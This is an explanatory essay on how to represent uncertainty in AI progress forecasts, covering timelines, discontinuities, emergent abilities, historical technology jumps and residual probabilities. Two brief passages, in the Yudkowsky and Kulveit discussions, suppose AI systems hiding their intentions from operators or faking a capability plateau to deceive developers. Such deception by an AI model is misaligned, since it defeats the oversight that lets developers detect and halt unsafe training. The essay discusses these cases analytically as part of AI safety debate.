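# Representing uncertain AI futures: ranges, probabilities and unanticipated discontinuities

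## What a forecast of AI progress says and what it can miss

A forecast of AI progress is a prediction of how capable AI systems will become, how fast they will improve or how they will affect the world. Most public forecasts are AI timelines, which predict when AI will reach a stated level of ability or effect. The usual target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Officials consult these forecasts when they set policy, investors when they choose what to fund and laboratories when they plan research.

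Every forecast of AI progress has a target and a set of assumptions, and either can matter more than the headline year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research institute RAND, cites a large survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Assumptions are easier to overlook. In an older survey, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked respondents to assume that scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption", so the respondents' forecasts do not account for a war that halts research.

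### The forms a forecast takes

A point forecast is a single value. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), objects that the entry doesn't define AGI, so it is unclear how anyone could grade it a year later. A single year also doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, writes in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened.

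A range forecast gives a lower and an upper value, with a stated chance that the outcome lies between them. Public statements tend to omit this chance. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that AGI could arrive within two to three years, having earlier said three to five, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. A listener cannot tell from this how much AGI arriving in 2031 would surprise him. His colleague Shane Legg instead gave a probability for a fixed date. Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 that Legg had raised his probability of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65%.

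Legg's figure is one point on a probability curve, which assigns a probability to every range of outcomes. Ord reproduces the curve that Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AGI early, held in the spring of 2026 for AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". It peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median, the year by which he thought arrival as likely as not, was 2030. Other percentiles mark the years by which he gave arrival other probabilities. His 10th percentile was 2027 and his 90th was after 2050, so his 80% range ran from one year ahead to about twenty-five.

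The mean is the average of all the years, each weighted by its probability, and it can be far from the median. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. Half chose a year before 2040, but the average answer was 2081, because respondents could choose years as late as 5000 but none in the past. This is an average across people, but a long tail of late years also makes the mean of one person's probability curve later.

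A scenario describes a course of events, with or without a probability attached. The best known, *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo and several co-authors, follows a laboratory whose AI systems speed up their own development. Ord recounts that by the time they were writing it, Kokotajlo saw 2027 as an illustrative early case and no longer as his median. Many news outlets nevertheless reported it as a precise prediction.

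### Sudden or gradual, considered or not

Discussions of surprise in AI often confuse whether a change is sudden with whether the forecaster had thought of it. A discontinuity is a jump in a particular measure well beyond what that measure's earlier trend implied. An unanticipated development is an event or cause that was not among the possibilities the forecaster had considered. A change can therefore be discontinuous, unanticipated, both or neither.

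| | On the forecaster's list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Known methods keep improving at an uncertain pace | Language models grow, over several years, into the main route to general AI |
| Sudden | An AI system solves a famous open problem on a date nobody could name | A training method nobody was watching lifts test scores within months |

A forecaster can foresee a gradual change and its causes but still misjudge its pace. In March 2025 Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, argued that four drivers of progress would keep working through 2028: training on more data, reinforcement learning, using more computation to answer questions, and software that lets models act as agents. They have so far. But in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that his forecasts for the end of 2026 were too low, and that superforecasters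 (people with strong records on geopolitical questions) had underestimated progress by more.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is an example of a jump that people foresaw but could not date. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize for a proof. That jump may have come on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof he had prepared with the company's model Claude. Inc. Russia reported that the proof had passed the main independent technical checks within a week, though the institute had not yet recognised it.

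The newest AI timelines belong in the same cell, because they concern a milestone that forecasters had anticipated but that now looks set to come early. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calls the current speed-up of AI research by AI "very unexpected". The update considers it likely that in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development, a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human ones without AI. This milestone already had a name, a definition and a forecast curve, and Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given it a 50% chance of coming before 2029.

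The rise of language models is a better example of the latter. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, an essay by a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, points out that observers in general failed to predict it, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worked entirely on the future of AI. The models improved with scale over several years, in public and without a single leap, yet people who had thought hard about AI still didn't include the change in their lists of possibilities.

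Whether a jump in AI progress counts as unforeseen depends on what the forecaster had considered. Ord attributes the recent leaps in mathematics and coding to a training loop in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training reinforces whatever worked; *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) summarises the argument. A leap from that loop is unforeseen to a forecaster who had considered only larger models as a source of progress, but foreseen to a colleague who had written the loop down. Forecasters cannot give examples of future jumps that they themselves have not foreseen, because naming a jump requires having thought of it.

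### What a probability curve can hold

A probability curve can represent both cells on the left. For a gradual change, the forecaster spreads her probability over faster and slower rates of growth. For a jump of unknown date, she spreads it over the possible dates. Suppose she gives a breakthrough a 10% chance each year until it happens. The chance that it has happened within *n* years is then 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 41% after five years and 65% after ten. This curve is smooth, even though the event is abrupt, because she is uncertain about the date. If she instead forecasts the level, five years ahead, of a measure that the breakthrough would raise, the curve has two humps, with 59% of her probability near the old trend and 41% near the higher level.

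The cells on the right raise the problem that a forecaster's list of possibilities may be incomplete before she assigns a probability to anything on it. Probabilities over a list add up to 100%, so unless she sets some aside for "something not on the list", she gives zero probability to everything she hasn't thought of. The *Hurdles* essay makes this point about Bayesian reasoning, the method of revising probabilities as evidence comes in. The method describes a perfect reasoner, whose hypotheses include the true one. People sometimes leave the true one out, and *Hurdles* suggests that they usually do when thinking about AI.

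A probability curve over arrival dates can hide a forecaster's failure to anticipate how AI will reach a target, because the curve covers every future year. Suppose AI reaches the target in 2034 by a route she never considered. Her curve gave 2034 some probability, so judged by the date alone, she missed nothing. But she based that probability on other routes, with different leading companies and warning signs, and whatever she prepared for 2034 was meant for those routes.

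Sometimes a forecast also leaves out the outcome itself. Today's systems do much of their reasoning in ordinary human language, which developers can read. Ord considers this an extraordinary and unexpected advantage for safety, one that earlier thinkers about AI would have found miraculous. A forecast of when AGI will arrive can't include this development, however wide its range, because it covers only dates.

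### A forecast with two branches

A summary of a forecast can leave out possibilities even when the forecaster has listed them all. For example, a forecaster in 2026 might see two equally likely ways for AI to reach some target. In the early branch, current methods keep working and AI reaches the target around 2029, with a standard deviation of 1 year. In the stall branch, current methods stop producing progress and AI reaches the target around 2045, after researchers have found new methods, with a standard deviation of 4 years. For a bell-shaped curve, about two-thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the centre, which here is 2028 to 2030 for the early branch and 2041 to 2049 for the stall branch.

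The mean of her forecast is 2037, halfway between the centres of the two branches. She thinks AGI is very unlikely to arrive that year, which is far too late for the early branch and early for the stall. A newspaper that printed "AGI expected in 2037" would report her mean correctly but mislead readers about what she believes. A smooth range from the late 2020s to the early 2050s would include 2037 without showing that she doubts it.

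The numbers are invented, but people do hold views of this shape. In the expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), some participants explained their answers by saying they expected AGI to "either arrive soon or not for a long time". As for the stall, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) allows that progress under the current paradigm may reach its natural limits by the end of the decade. Sarma and colleagues list what could cause another "AI winter", a period in which research slows: a technical plateau, shortages of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash or regulation. They don't develop that scenario, and their analysis largely assumes that scaling and investment continue.

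The world would change considerably in the sixteen years between the forecaster's two branches. Ord compares transformative AI in 2028 with transformative AI in 2035, and even that gap makes a large difference. In 2028 the American president, the leading companies and the main technologies would probably be the same as today. By 2035 a burst bubble may have eliminated the companies that moved first, China may lead in chips, and high unemployment may have changed what voters will accept from regulators. Even less of today's world would remain in 2045, so a plan for 2037 fits neither branch particularly well.

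### Knight's distinction, and three answers

The economist Frank Knight gave the standard vocabulary for asking where her even chance comes from. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) uses "risk" when we know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as in insurance. He reserves "uncertainty" for situations so nearly unique that we cannot form such a group. In his opening chapter, he even writes that a measurable uncertainty "is not in effect an uncertainty at all".

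By this standard the even chance is uncertainty, because nobody has a record of many comparable cases in which AI research did or did not stall. But writers who cite Knight against putting numbers on such questions claim more than he did. He observed that people express their opinions as probabilities anyway, and that in a single isolated case the difference between risk and uncertainty does not affect how people act. He also thought that one person's judgements could be grouped, and that their errors would then tend partly to cancel. A forecaster's track record is such a grouping, though Sarma and colleagues note that AI forecasting still has too few resolved questions to supply one.

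Knight also treats the events in the table's right-hand column separately. After listing the ways in which people differ in facing uncertainty, he adds occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgement. The forecaster's even chance is a shaky estimate, but it is for something she has thought of. No one has assigned a probability to the occurrences Knight describes, and the two problems need different remedies.

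Forecasters and planners disagree about the remedy. Ord thinks the right response to lasting disagreement among informed people is a sufficiently broad probability curve. His own has a median of 2038 and an 80% range from three years to a hundred. Planners can then divide their work between preparing for early and late arrival without first settling who is right.

Others would keep distinct scenarios separate, arguing that early and late arrival have different causes and call for different preparations, and that merging them into one curve hides these differences. Ord's treatment of Kokotajlo's curve gives this view some support. He divides the curve by presidential term, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later, and calls these "very different scenarios".

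Sarma and colleagues want to replace numerical forecasts with scenarios, much as defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. The *Hurdles* essay warns that scenario planning could be worse than forecasting, because it may assume even more strongly that planners know what form events will take, and may offer no way to notice that every scenario is wrong.

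## Choosing a measure, and how often measures jump

A forecaster has to decide what to measure before she can choose between probabilities and scenarios. The same improvement in an AI system can be a steady increase on one measure and a discontinuity on another.

### A task of 100 steps

Suppose an AI system has to complete a task of 100 steps, such as preparing a company's accounts, and a mistake at any step ruins the result. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, and mistakes at different steps are independent, it completes the task with probability *p*¹⁰⁰. A system that is 97% reliable at each step succeeds about 5% of the time. At 99% it succeeds about 37% of the time, and at 99.7% about 74%. An increase of less than three percentage points in reliability per step therefore turns a system that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds.

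The error rate per step fell to about a third each time, from 3% to 1% to 0.3%. The table adds one earlier and one later model to this trend and shows how all five would do on tasks of different lengths.

| Errors per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 39% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 3% | 74% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | under 0.1% |
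| 0.3% | 97% | 74% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

When the 100-step test shows its biggest gains, the 10-step test is close to its maximum and the 1,000-step test has hardly moved. A forecaster with results from only one test could report a leap, a slowdown or no progress, depending on which test she saw. The length of task that the system completes half the time shows a steadier trend. It is 23 steps at a 3% error rate, 69 at 1% and 231 at 0.3%, so it roughly triples with each model. The research organisation METR's time horizons are a measure of this kind, with length counted in human working time.

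The example is simpler than real work. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which spreads the rise in average success over a longer period. Systems can also correct themselves. If the 97% system learns to notice and repair half of its mistakes, its uncorrected errors fall from 3% to 1.5% per step and its success rate on the task rises from 5% to 22%. Its error rate on first attempts stays the same, so a forecaster who tracked only that rate would have had no warning of the improvement.

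### Sudden abilities in language models

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether language models acquire abilities suddenly. That year Wei and colleagues reported that on some tasks models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then improved rapidly. The tasks included multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, according to *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026). Ganguli and colleagues concluded that dangerous abilities might also appear without warning as models grew.

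Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring might be producing the jumps. Many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer, so a model that gets most digits of a sum right scores the same as one that gets none. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how they contrasted accuracy, which jumps as models get larger, with loss, which falls along a smooth and predictable curve. Loss measures how little probability a model gives to the correct text. The 100-step example shows the same pattern. Their reply helps with predicting the jump, but the jump still matters to anyone who needs the whole sum to be correct.

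Scoring does not explain every jump. Schaeffer and colleagues found that about 8% of the datasets with the sharpest jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, kept them under smoother scoring. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) points to this result and offers chance as an explanation. Training starts from random values set by a number called the seed, and researchers usually train only one model of each size. Zhao and colleagues trained small models from 200 seeds at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

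At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, depending on whether the model had learned a method that carried over to longer sums. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. On a similar counting task with 250 seeds, the researchers could pick one seed whose scores jumped as the models grew and another whose scores rose almost in a straight line.

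An average can hide how individual runs score, as some invented numbers show. Suppose each run scores either 0% or 80%, and the chance of a successful run is 30% for a small model, 45% for a medium one and 60% for a large one. The average score rises smoothly from 24% to 36% to 48%, although no run scores any of these. The most common score is 0% for the small and medium models and 80% for the large one. The forecaster whose mean fell in 2037, between her two branches, had the same problem.

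Zhao and colleagues found the same clusters in an existing language model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They reset its last layer in 80 random ways and continued training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. With 5% exam questions in the mix, most of the 80 models scored near zero because they could not answer in the required format. With 10%, one group stayed near zero and another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or higher. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with the loss on the exam questions, so all-or-nothing scoring had not created them. The distribution of overall training loss across the models, by contrast, had a single smooth peak.

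Much of the "ability" in this experiment was learning to answer in the right format, and resetting one layer is only a low-compute substitute for training a large model 80 times. A follow-up, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026), used complete training runs instead. It studied the Pythia models, whose developers saved copies throughout training, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but some of the smaller models never did. Models of the same size learned it at very different points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

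In each successful run, the probability the model assigned to the right answer stayed tiny and then shot up between one saved copy and the next. Probability is continuous, so the jump did not come from a pass mark. Baherwani and colleagues traced it to the model's attention patterns, which determine the earlier words it uses to predict the next one. Transplanting up to 16 of the new patterns into the copy saved just before the jump closed most of the performance gap between the two copies.

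These results partly support both of the original positions. The overall loss can fall smoothly while particular abilities arrive abruptly, and the size at which one model acquires an ability is partly luck. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a forecaster should predict both the chance that a run succeeds and how well a successful run performs. Nobody has tested this with hundreds of seeds on the largest models, because the training would cost too much. Companies usually train a single model at the largest size, so the public sees only one of the results that training could have produced.

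### Jumps in the history of technology

The experiments show that jumps can happen, but not how often to expect them in measures people care about. Forecasters often use AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of technological history last updated substantially in 2020, to estimate this. The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. In their example, a measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years.

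AI Impacts counted a jump of at least ten years as substantial and one of at least a hundred years as large. A researcher also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning a clear departure from a well-established trend. The group examined 38 trends and found 88 substantial jumps, of which 39 were large. Fourteen of the large jumps were also robust, and they came from ten events.

| Event | Measure that jumped | Size in years of earlier progress |
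|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | The same | 1,335 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
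| Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| Paris Gun | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Several of these jumps disappear under a slightly different measure. Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the first Atlantic cable took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship was faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per unit of weight than earlier explosives, but AI Impacts could not establish that they produced explosions more cheaply.

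Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large, robust jump. This overstates how common such jumps are, because the researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them. The average rate over the years covered was about 0.1% per trend per year. Even so, Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought. AI Impacts' earlier *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* said that advances worth more than ten years of past progress seem to be rare. It excluded measures that start from zero, which matters for AI because forecasts often concern the first system able to do something.

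In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by examining 50 technologies that he considered a random enough sample. He estimated that between 8% and 24% of them had shown a big discontinuity. A reply from AI Impacts' side said that AI Impacts had investigated seven of the technologies Sempere marked as plausible big jumps, and had confirmed big jumps in three. The reply added that many of his entries were broad categories, such as robotics, so the rate for a single technology should be much lower.

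A more basic objection is that the number of jumps depends on which curve the forecaster extends. Suppose a measure starts at 100, reaches 200 after ten years and 400 after twenty, and then a new design takes it to 1,600 in year thirty. The design is ten years ahead of trend if the forecaster assumed doubling every ten years, but 70 years ahead if she extended a straight line drawn from the first point to the third. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, researchers judged the fit themselves, assumed a straight line or an exponential curve unless the data clearly had another shape, and leaned towards exponential when unsure.

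The choice of trend can greatly change how many jumps are found, as ship sizes show. Using linear or exponential trends, AI Impacts found eleven jumps in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships and six in their displacement. Using a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a fixed date, it found none, and the jump from the *Great Eastern* shrank from about 400 years of progress to 11 or 13. But the hyperbola isn't a safe default either, because it implied ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s, and according to Grace, nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

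Measuring jumps in years of progress causes a separate problem for AI. Ten years of progress is a modest jump in a slow technology, but if an AI measure doubles every six months, it is a factor of about a million. A model eight times better than the trend would be only eighteen months ahead and would not count as a ten-year jump. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or in image recognition when AlexNet, a neural network, won a contest in 2012. Neither result rules out smaller jumps that would ruin a two-year plan.

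Grace's most useful finding for forecasters may be that jumps tend to come with changes in growth rate. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump shouldn't just move the old trend line upwards and keep its slope.

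### Whether smooth trends give warning

If underlying progress is smooth, someone watching the right measure might see a jump coming. Two researchers on AI risk, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, have disagreed about this for years. In a 2018 essay, Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to make than the full version, so when many people are trying, somebody will make the worse version first. By this argument, slightly less powerful AI should already be changing the world before AI becomes extremely powerful. He proposed testing this by whether world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

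Yudkowsky commented on the essay in September 2021. He accepted that every breakthrough has precursors but said they need not have much effect. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, came before AlphaFold 2, but he thought only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other methods. He expected an AI that could hide 95% of its intentions from its operators to behave very differently from one that could hide all of them, since the weaker system would have reason to wait. He also expected world output to stay on trend until very late, because regulation and slow adoption keep new abilities out of the economy.

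Yudkowsky's main precedent was human evolution. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes the argument that humans and chimpanzees share 95% of their DNA, which suggests that general intelligence has a threshold beyond which ability grows enormously. Christiano answered that AI companies select for usefulness, which evolution did not, and that people rarely miss easy ways to improve a valuable product. Yudkowsky replied that this only explains away an awkward case, without showing that intelligence improves smoothly when companies pursue it.

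AI Impacts' data give some support to Christiano's claim that progress is smoothest where people are trying hardest. Trends in particular features of products, such as the size of ships, had 4.6 jumps each on average, against 0.7 for the other measures. The Paris Gun also fits the claim. It reached a record altitude because the German army wanted to frighten Parisians, and few people had been trying to shoot that high. Nuclear weapons fit it much less well, because the Manhattan Project was an enormous investment and did not first produce a series of slightly weaker bombs. The superconductor also fits poorly, because the accepted theory seemed to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin, and the new material superconducted above 90.

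The intercontinental missile partly supports each view. A missile must reach roughly 7,000 knots to coast across the Atlantic, so the first one was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace notes that someone tracking the rise in rocket speeds could have predicted the jump. That person would also have needed to know about the threshold, and to have been tracking rockets when aeroplanes held the record. Yudkowsky's strongest point is that a smooth curve is no use as a warning if it is found only afterwards.

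Even a curve chosen in advance helps only if people have enough time to act on it. In the 100-step example, a system with a 1% error rate comes between the one that nearly always fails and the one that usually succeeds. If the error rate falls by two-thirds each year, the change takes two years and people can study the middle system. If AI speeds up its own development and the change takes two weeks, the middle system still exists, as Christiano's argument requires, but hardly anyone can act on what they learn from it. The two sides therefore need to compare the length of the transition with how long governments and companies take to respond. Historical frequencies do little to settle the disagreement. In the discussion that followed, Rohin Shah started from about a 5% chance of a jump in AI, based on other technologies, while Rob Bensinger thought that the record of ships and buildings provides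 almost no evidence about minds.

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, suggests why the debate has moved so little. In *Continuity Assumptions* he treats belief in a smooth or a jumpy world as a deep prior, an expectation people bring to the evidence. He thinks it comes more from a lifetime of doing mathematics and science than from particular observations. Single results hardly change it, and clever people can usually reinterpret them to fit. For example, people who believe in thresholds and people who believe in underlying smooth progress both see a sudden gain in arithmetic as support for their view.

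Kulveit favours continuity, which he says would produce intermediate systems, such as models that try to deceive their developers but do it badly. Developers who tested for deception throughout training could notice it increasing and stop the training, and would have more than one chance to get safety right. A commenter on the essay asked him to imagine a new algorithm that goes from the level of a small child to superintelligence in 24 hours. Kulveit answered that developers with good oversight could still halt the training at around human level. Another commenter doubted this because a deceptive system might fake a plateau at that point. Continuity would therefore help only if developers can measure the relevant ability and choose to act on the results.

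### Which measures to choose

A forecaster who is unsure which of these pictures is right can choose measures that are informative under both. She needs at least one smooth measure of what drives performance. In the 100-step example this is the error rate per step, and for a language model it might be the loss on correct answers to a particular kind of question. Overall loss is a weaker choice, because in Zhao and colleagues' experiments it did not show which models had learned the skill. If possible, she should use several training runs and record both the average result and how many runs succeed. Before new results arrive, she should also write down the curve she intends to extend, so that she can't later pick one that makes a jump disappear.

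She also needs a threshold that matters to whoever will use the forecast. For a firm, this might be the success rate at which it no longer pays to have an employee check every set of accounts. If that rate is 70% on 100 steps, the formula gives a threshold error rate of about 0.36% per step. If she sees errors fall from 3% to 1%, she can work out that another threefold reduction will cross the threshold, although the success rate is still only 37%. If actual success departs from the formula's prediction, the system has probably changed in a way the smooth measure doesn't capture, such as learning to repair its own mistakes.

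Finally, she should check that her measures can still show improvement. A test with a maximum score flattens near the top even if the system keeps improving, and faulty questions can put the practical maximum below 100%. In the table, cutting the error rate from 0.3% to 0.1% raises success on 10 steps by only two points, but raises success on 1,000 steps from 5% to 37%. To avoid mistaking the two-point gain for a slowdown, she can add harder tasks before scores on the old ones approach the maximum, or use a scale that links tests of different difficulty, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. Very hard tests miss early improvement instead. The 1,000-step test stayed near zero while errors per step fell from 9% to 1%, so anyone relying on it would have concluded that the system wasn't improving.

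## Listing the possibilities, including those nobody has named

Once the forecaster has a measure and a trend to extend, she can list the ways the measure might depart from the trend. This list matters as much as the probabilities she later assigns to its items. The probability she sets aside for possibilities not on the list is called the residual.

### Drawing up the branches

A forecaster can start by listing what keeps the current trend going. AI progress depends on computing power, researchers, their methods and governments that allow the work to continue. A change in any of these could change the trend. Chips, electricity or money could run short. AI systems could take over enough of the research to speed it up. Somebody could find a new method, or a law or a war could halt the work.

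Several of these could happen in the same few years, and a war could cause a shortage of chips. The probabilities will only add up to 100% if the branches don't overlap, so she can define each branch by the first cause to change the trend. The table shows a list like this for the next five years, with invented probabilities.

| First cause to bend the trend | Effect on the measure | Probability |
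|---|---|---|
| None within five years | Stays near the old line | 35% |
| Limits on compute | Slower growth | 20% |
| AI speeds up AI research | Faster growth | 20% |
| A new method | A jump, perhaps with faster growth afterwards | 10% |
| A halt by law or war | Little or no growth | 5% |
| Something not on the list (the residual) | Unknown | 10% |

She also has to decide what each heading covers. A ban on chip exports could count as a limit on compute or as a halt by law. "A new method" is a bigger problem because it could cover almost any surprise from a laboratory. She could list a few examples under it and count a breakthrough as unlisted if none of them calls for the same preparations. Otherwise she could claim to have foreseen any breakthrough.

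Robert de Neufville, a professional forecaster for Metaculus, describes two ways to think about events without precedent, and both can add branches. A forecaster can project a chain of events forward, as a pedestrian does when he judges, without accident statistics, whether an approaching car will hit him. She can also compare the event with more routine ones, for example by using the way conventional wars escalate to think about a nuclear war. A third technique, which the psychologist Gary Klein calls a premortem, is to imagine that the forecast has already failed badly and write down why. It works better when several people do this separately before comparing notes, because a group that starts by talking tends to settle on one list.

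Experts who take this much care can still miss possibilities. De Neufville recounts that before the first nuclear test in 1945, the bomb's designers considered whether the fireball would set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere's nitrogen. They concluded that such a reaction would die out, but acknowledged that "some other less simple mode of burning" might not. In effect, they kept a residual category but did not give it a probability. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb, tested in 1954, assumed that only one isotope of lithium would contribute to the explosion. A second isotope also contributed, and the yield was 2.5 times what they had calculated. The fallout exposed people in the Marshall Islands to high levels of radiation. A wide enough range for the yield would have included the result, even though nobody had listed the reaction that caused it.

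### Why people make the residual too small

In principle, a forecaster with a short list of possibilities can make up for it by assigning a large residual probability to everything not on the list. Psychologists have tested whether people do this, using a problem much simpler than AI. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong into branches, to ask people why a car might fail to start. The full tree had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants divided the cases in which a car won't start among the branches they saw.

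The researchers showed some participants a tree with three of the named branches removed. These participants should have assigned every failure from a missing branch to "all other problems".

| Branches removed | What "all other problems" should have received | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 8% |
| Starting system, ignition system, vandalism | 47% | 14% |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 61% | 23% |

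The middle column is the original 8% plus the share that the removed branches had in the full tree. Someone who ignored the missing branches and just scaled up the visible ones to total 100% would have given "all other problems" 13% in the second row and 17% in the third. Students whose tree lacked the starting system did hardly any better than that. Those whose tree lacked the battery did slightly better, perhaps because a flat battery is a familiar reason for a car not to start.

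Experienced mechanics made the same mistake, although they raised the residual by about half as much as they should have. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study, also found that people who knew the subject better were more accurate but still didn't fully adjust for what was missing. Expertise probably helps less with AI, because nobody has as much experience of the ways AI progress can change course as mechanics have of the ways cars break down.

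Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. The first is availability, meaning that people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, and the missing causes don't come to mind. The second is ambiguity about which causes belong under which heading. The third is credibility, meaning that people may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. To separate these, they varied how believable the story behind the tree was and, separately, had people produce causes of the fault themselves.

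All three could affect a forecast of AI progress. A forecaster who can't think of a fifth route to AGI will tend to judge one unlikely. She may also stretch the heading "a new method" to cover developments she would otherwise have called unforeseen. Readers of a published list are the most exposed to the credibility problem, because they assume the list includes every serious possibility.

The number of rows on a list also affects the probabilities people assign. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people gave a branch more weight when it appeared as two separate branches. Other experiments suggest this happens because people, including leading experts in decision analysis, start by giving every item an equal share and then adjust too little. Each of the six rows in the forecaster's table would start at about 17%. If she replaced "a new method" with five particular methods, the table would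 have ten rows, each starting at 10%. The residual would therefore start lower, although she had learned nothing about what is missing. On a very short list, the same habit could make the residual too large.

A sensible precaution is for the forecaster to start by setting the residual, the probability left for possibilities nobody has named, using a method that doesn't depend on how many branches she has listed. She can then divide the remaining probability among those branches. If she later adds a branch that was missing, she can take its probability from the residual, but splitting an existing branch into parts should leave the residual unchanged.

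### Three ways to put a number on it

The oldest method is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. If an event has happened in *s* of *n* trials, the rule puts its chance on the next trial at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Suppose the forecaster looks back over ten years and decides that no unlisted development changed the trend in any of them. The chance of one next year is then 1/12, or about 8%. The chance of at least one in the next five years is 5/16, or about 31%.

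Laplace's rule assumes that every year has the same unknown chance, that years are independent of each other, and that all values of this chance were equally plausible before seeing any data. The result also depends heavily on how she classifies the past. If she counts the rise of language models as an unlisted development in one of the ten years, next year's chance doubles to 17% and the five-year chance rises to 54%. If she keeps the count at zero but starts counting from seventy years ago, next year's chance falls to 1.4%.

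The rule also ignores everything a forecaster knows apart from the count. A turkey fed every day for 300 days would use it to calculate a 0.3% chance that tomorrow will be different, even if tomorrow is Thanksgiving. A rumour about the holiday would help the turkey more than another hundred days of data. Likewise, a forecaster who knows of a reason why the next five years will differ from the last ten should depart from the rule's estimate.

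The Good–Turing method estimates how likely the next event is to be of a kind never seen before. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, his wartime colleague in codebreaking. The estimate is the share of observations whose kind has appeared only once. The reasoning is that if we remove each observation from the record in turn and compare it with the rest, only those whose kind appeared once would have been new.

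For example, the forecaster might collect 20 past events that changed the pace of AI progress and sort them by cause. If three of the causes appear only once, the chance that the next such event has a new cause is 3/20, or 15%. To convert this into a chance over a period of time, she also needs to know how often such events happen. If one happens each year and the 15% stays constant, the chance of at least one new cause within five years is 56%.

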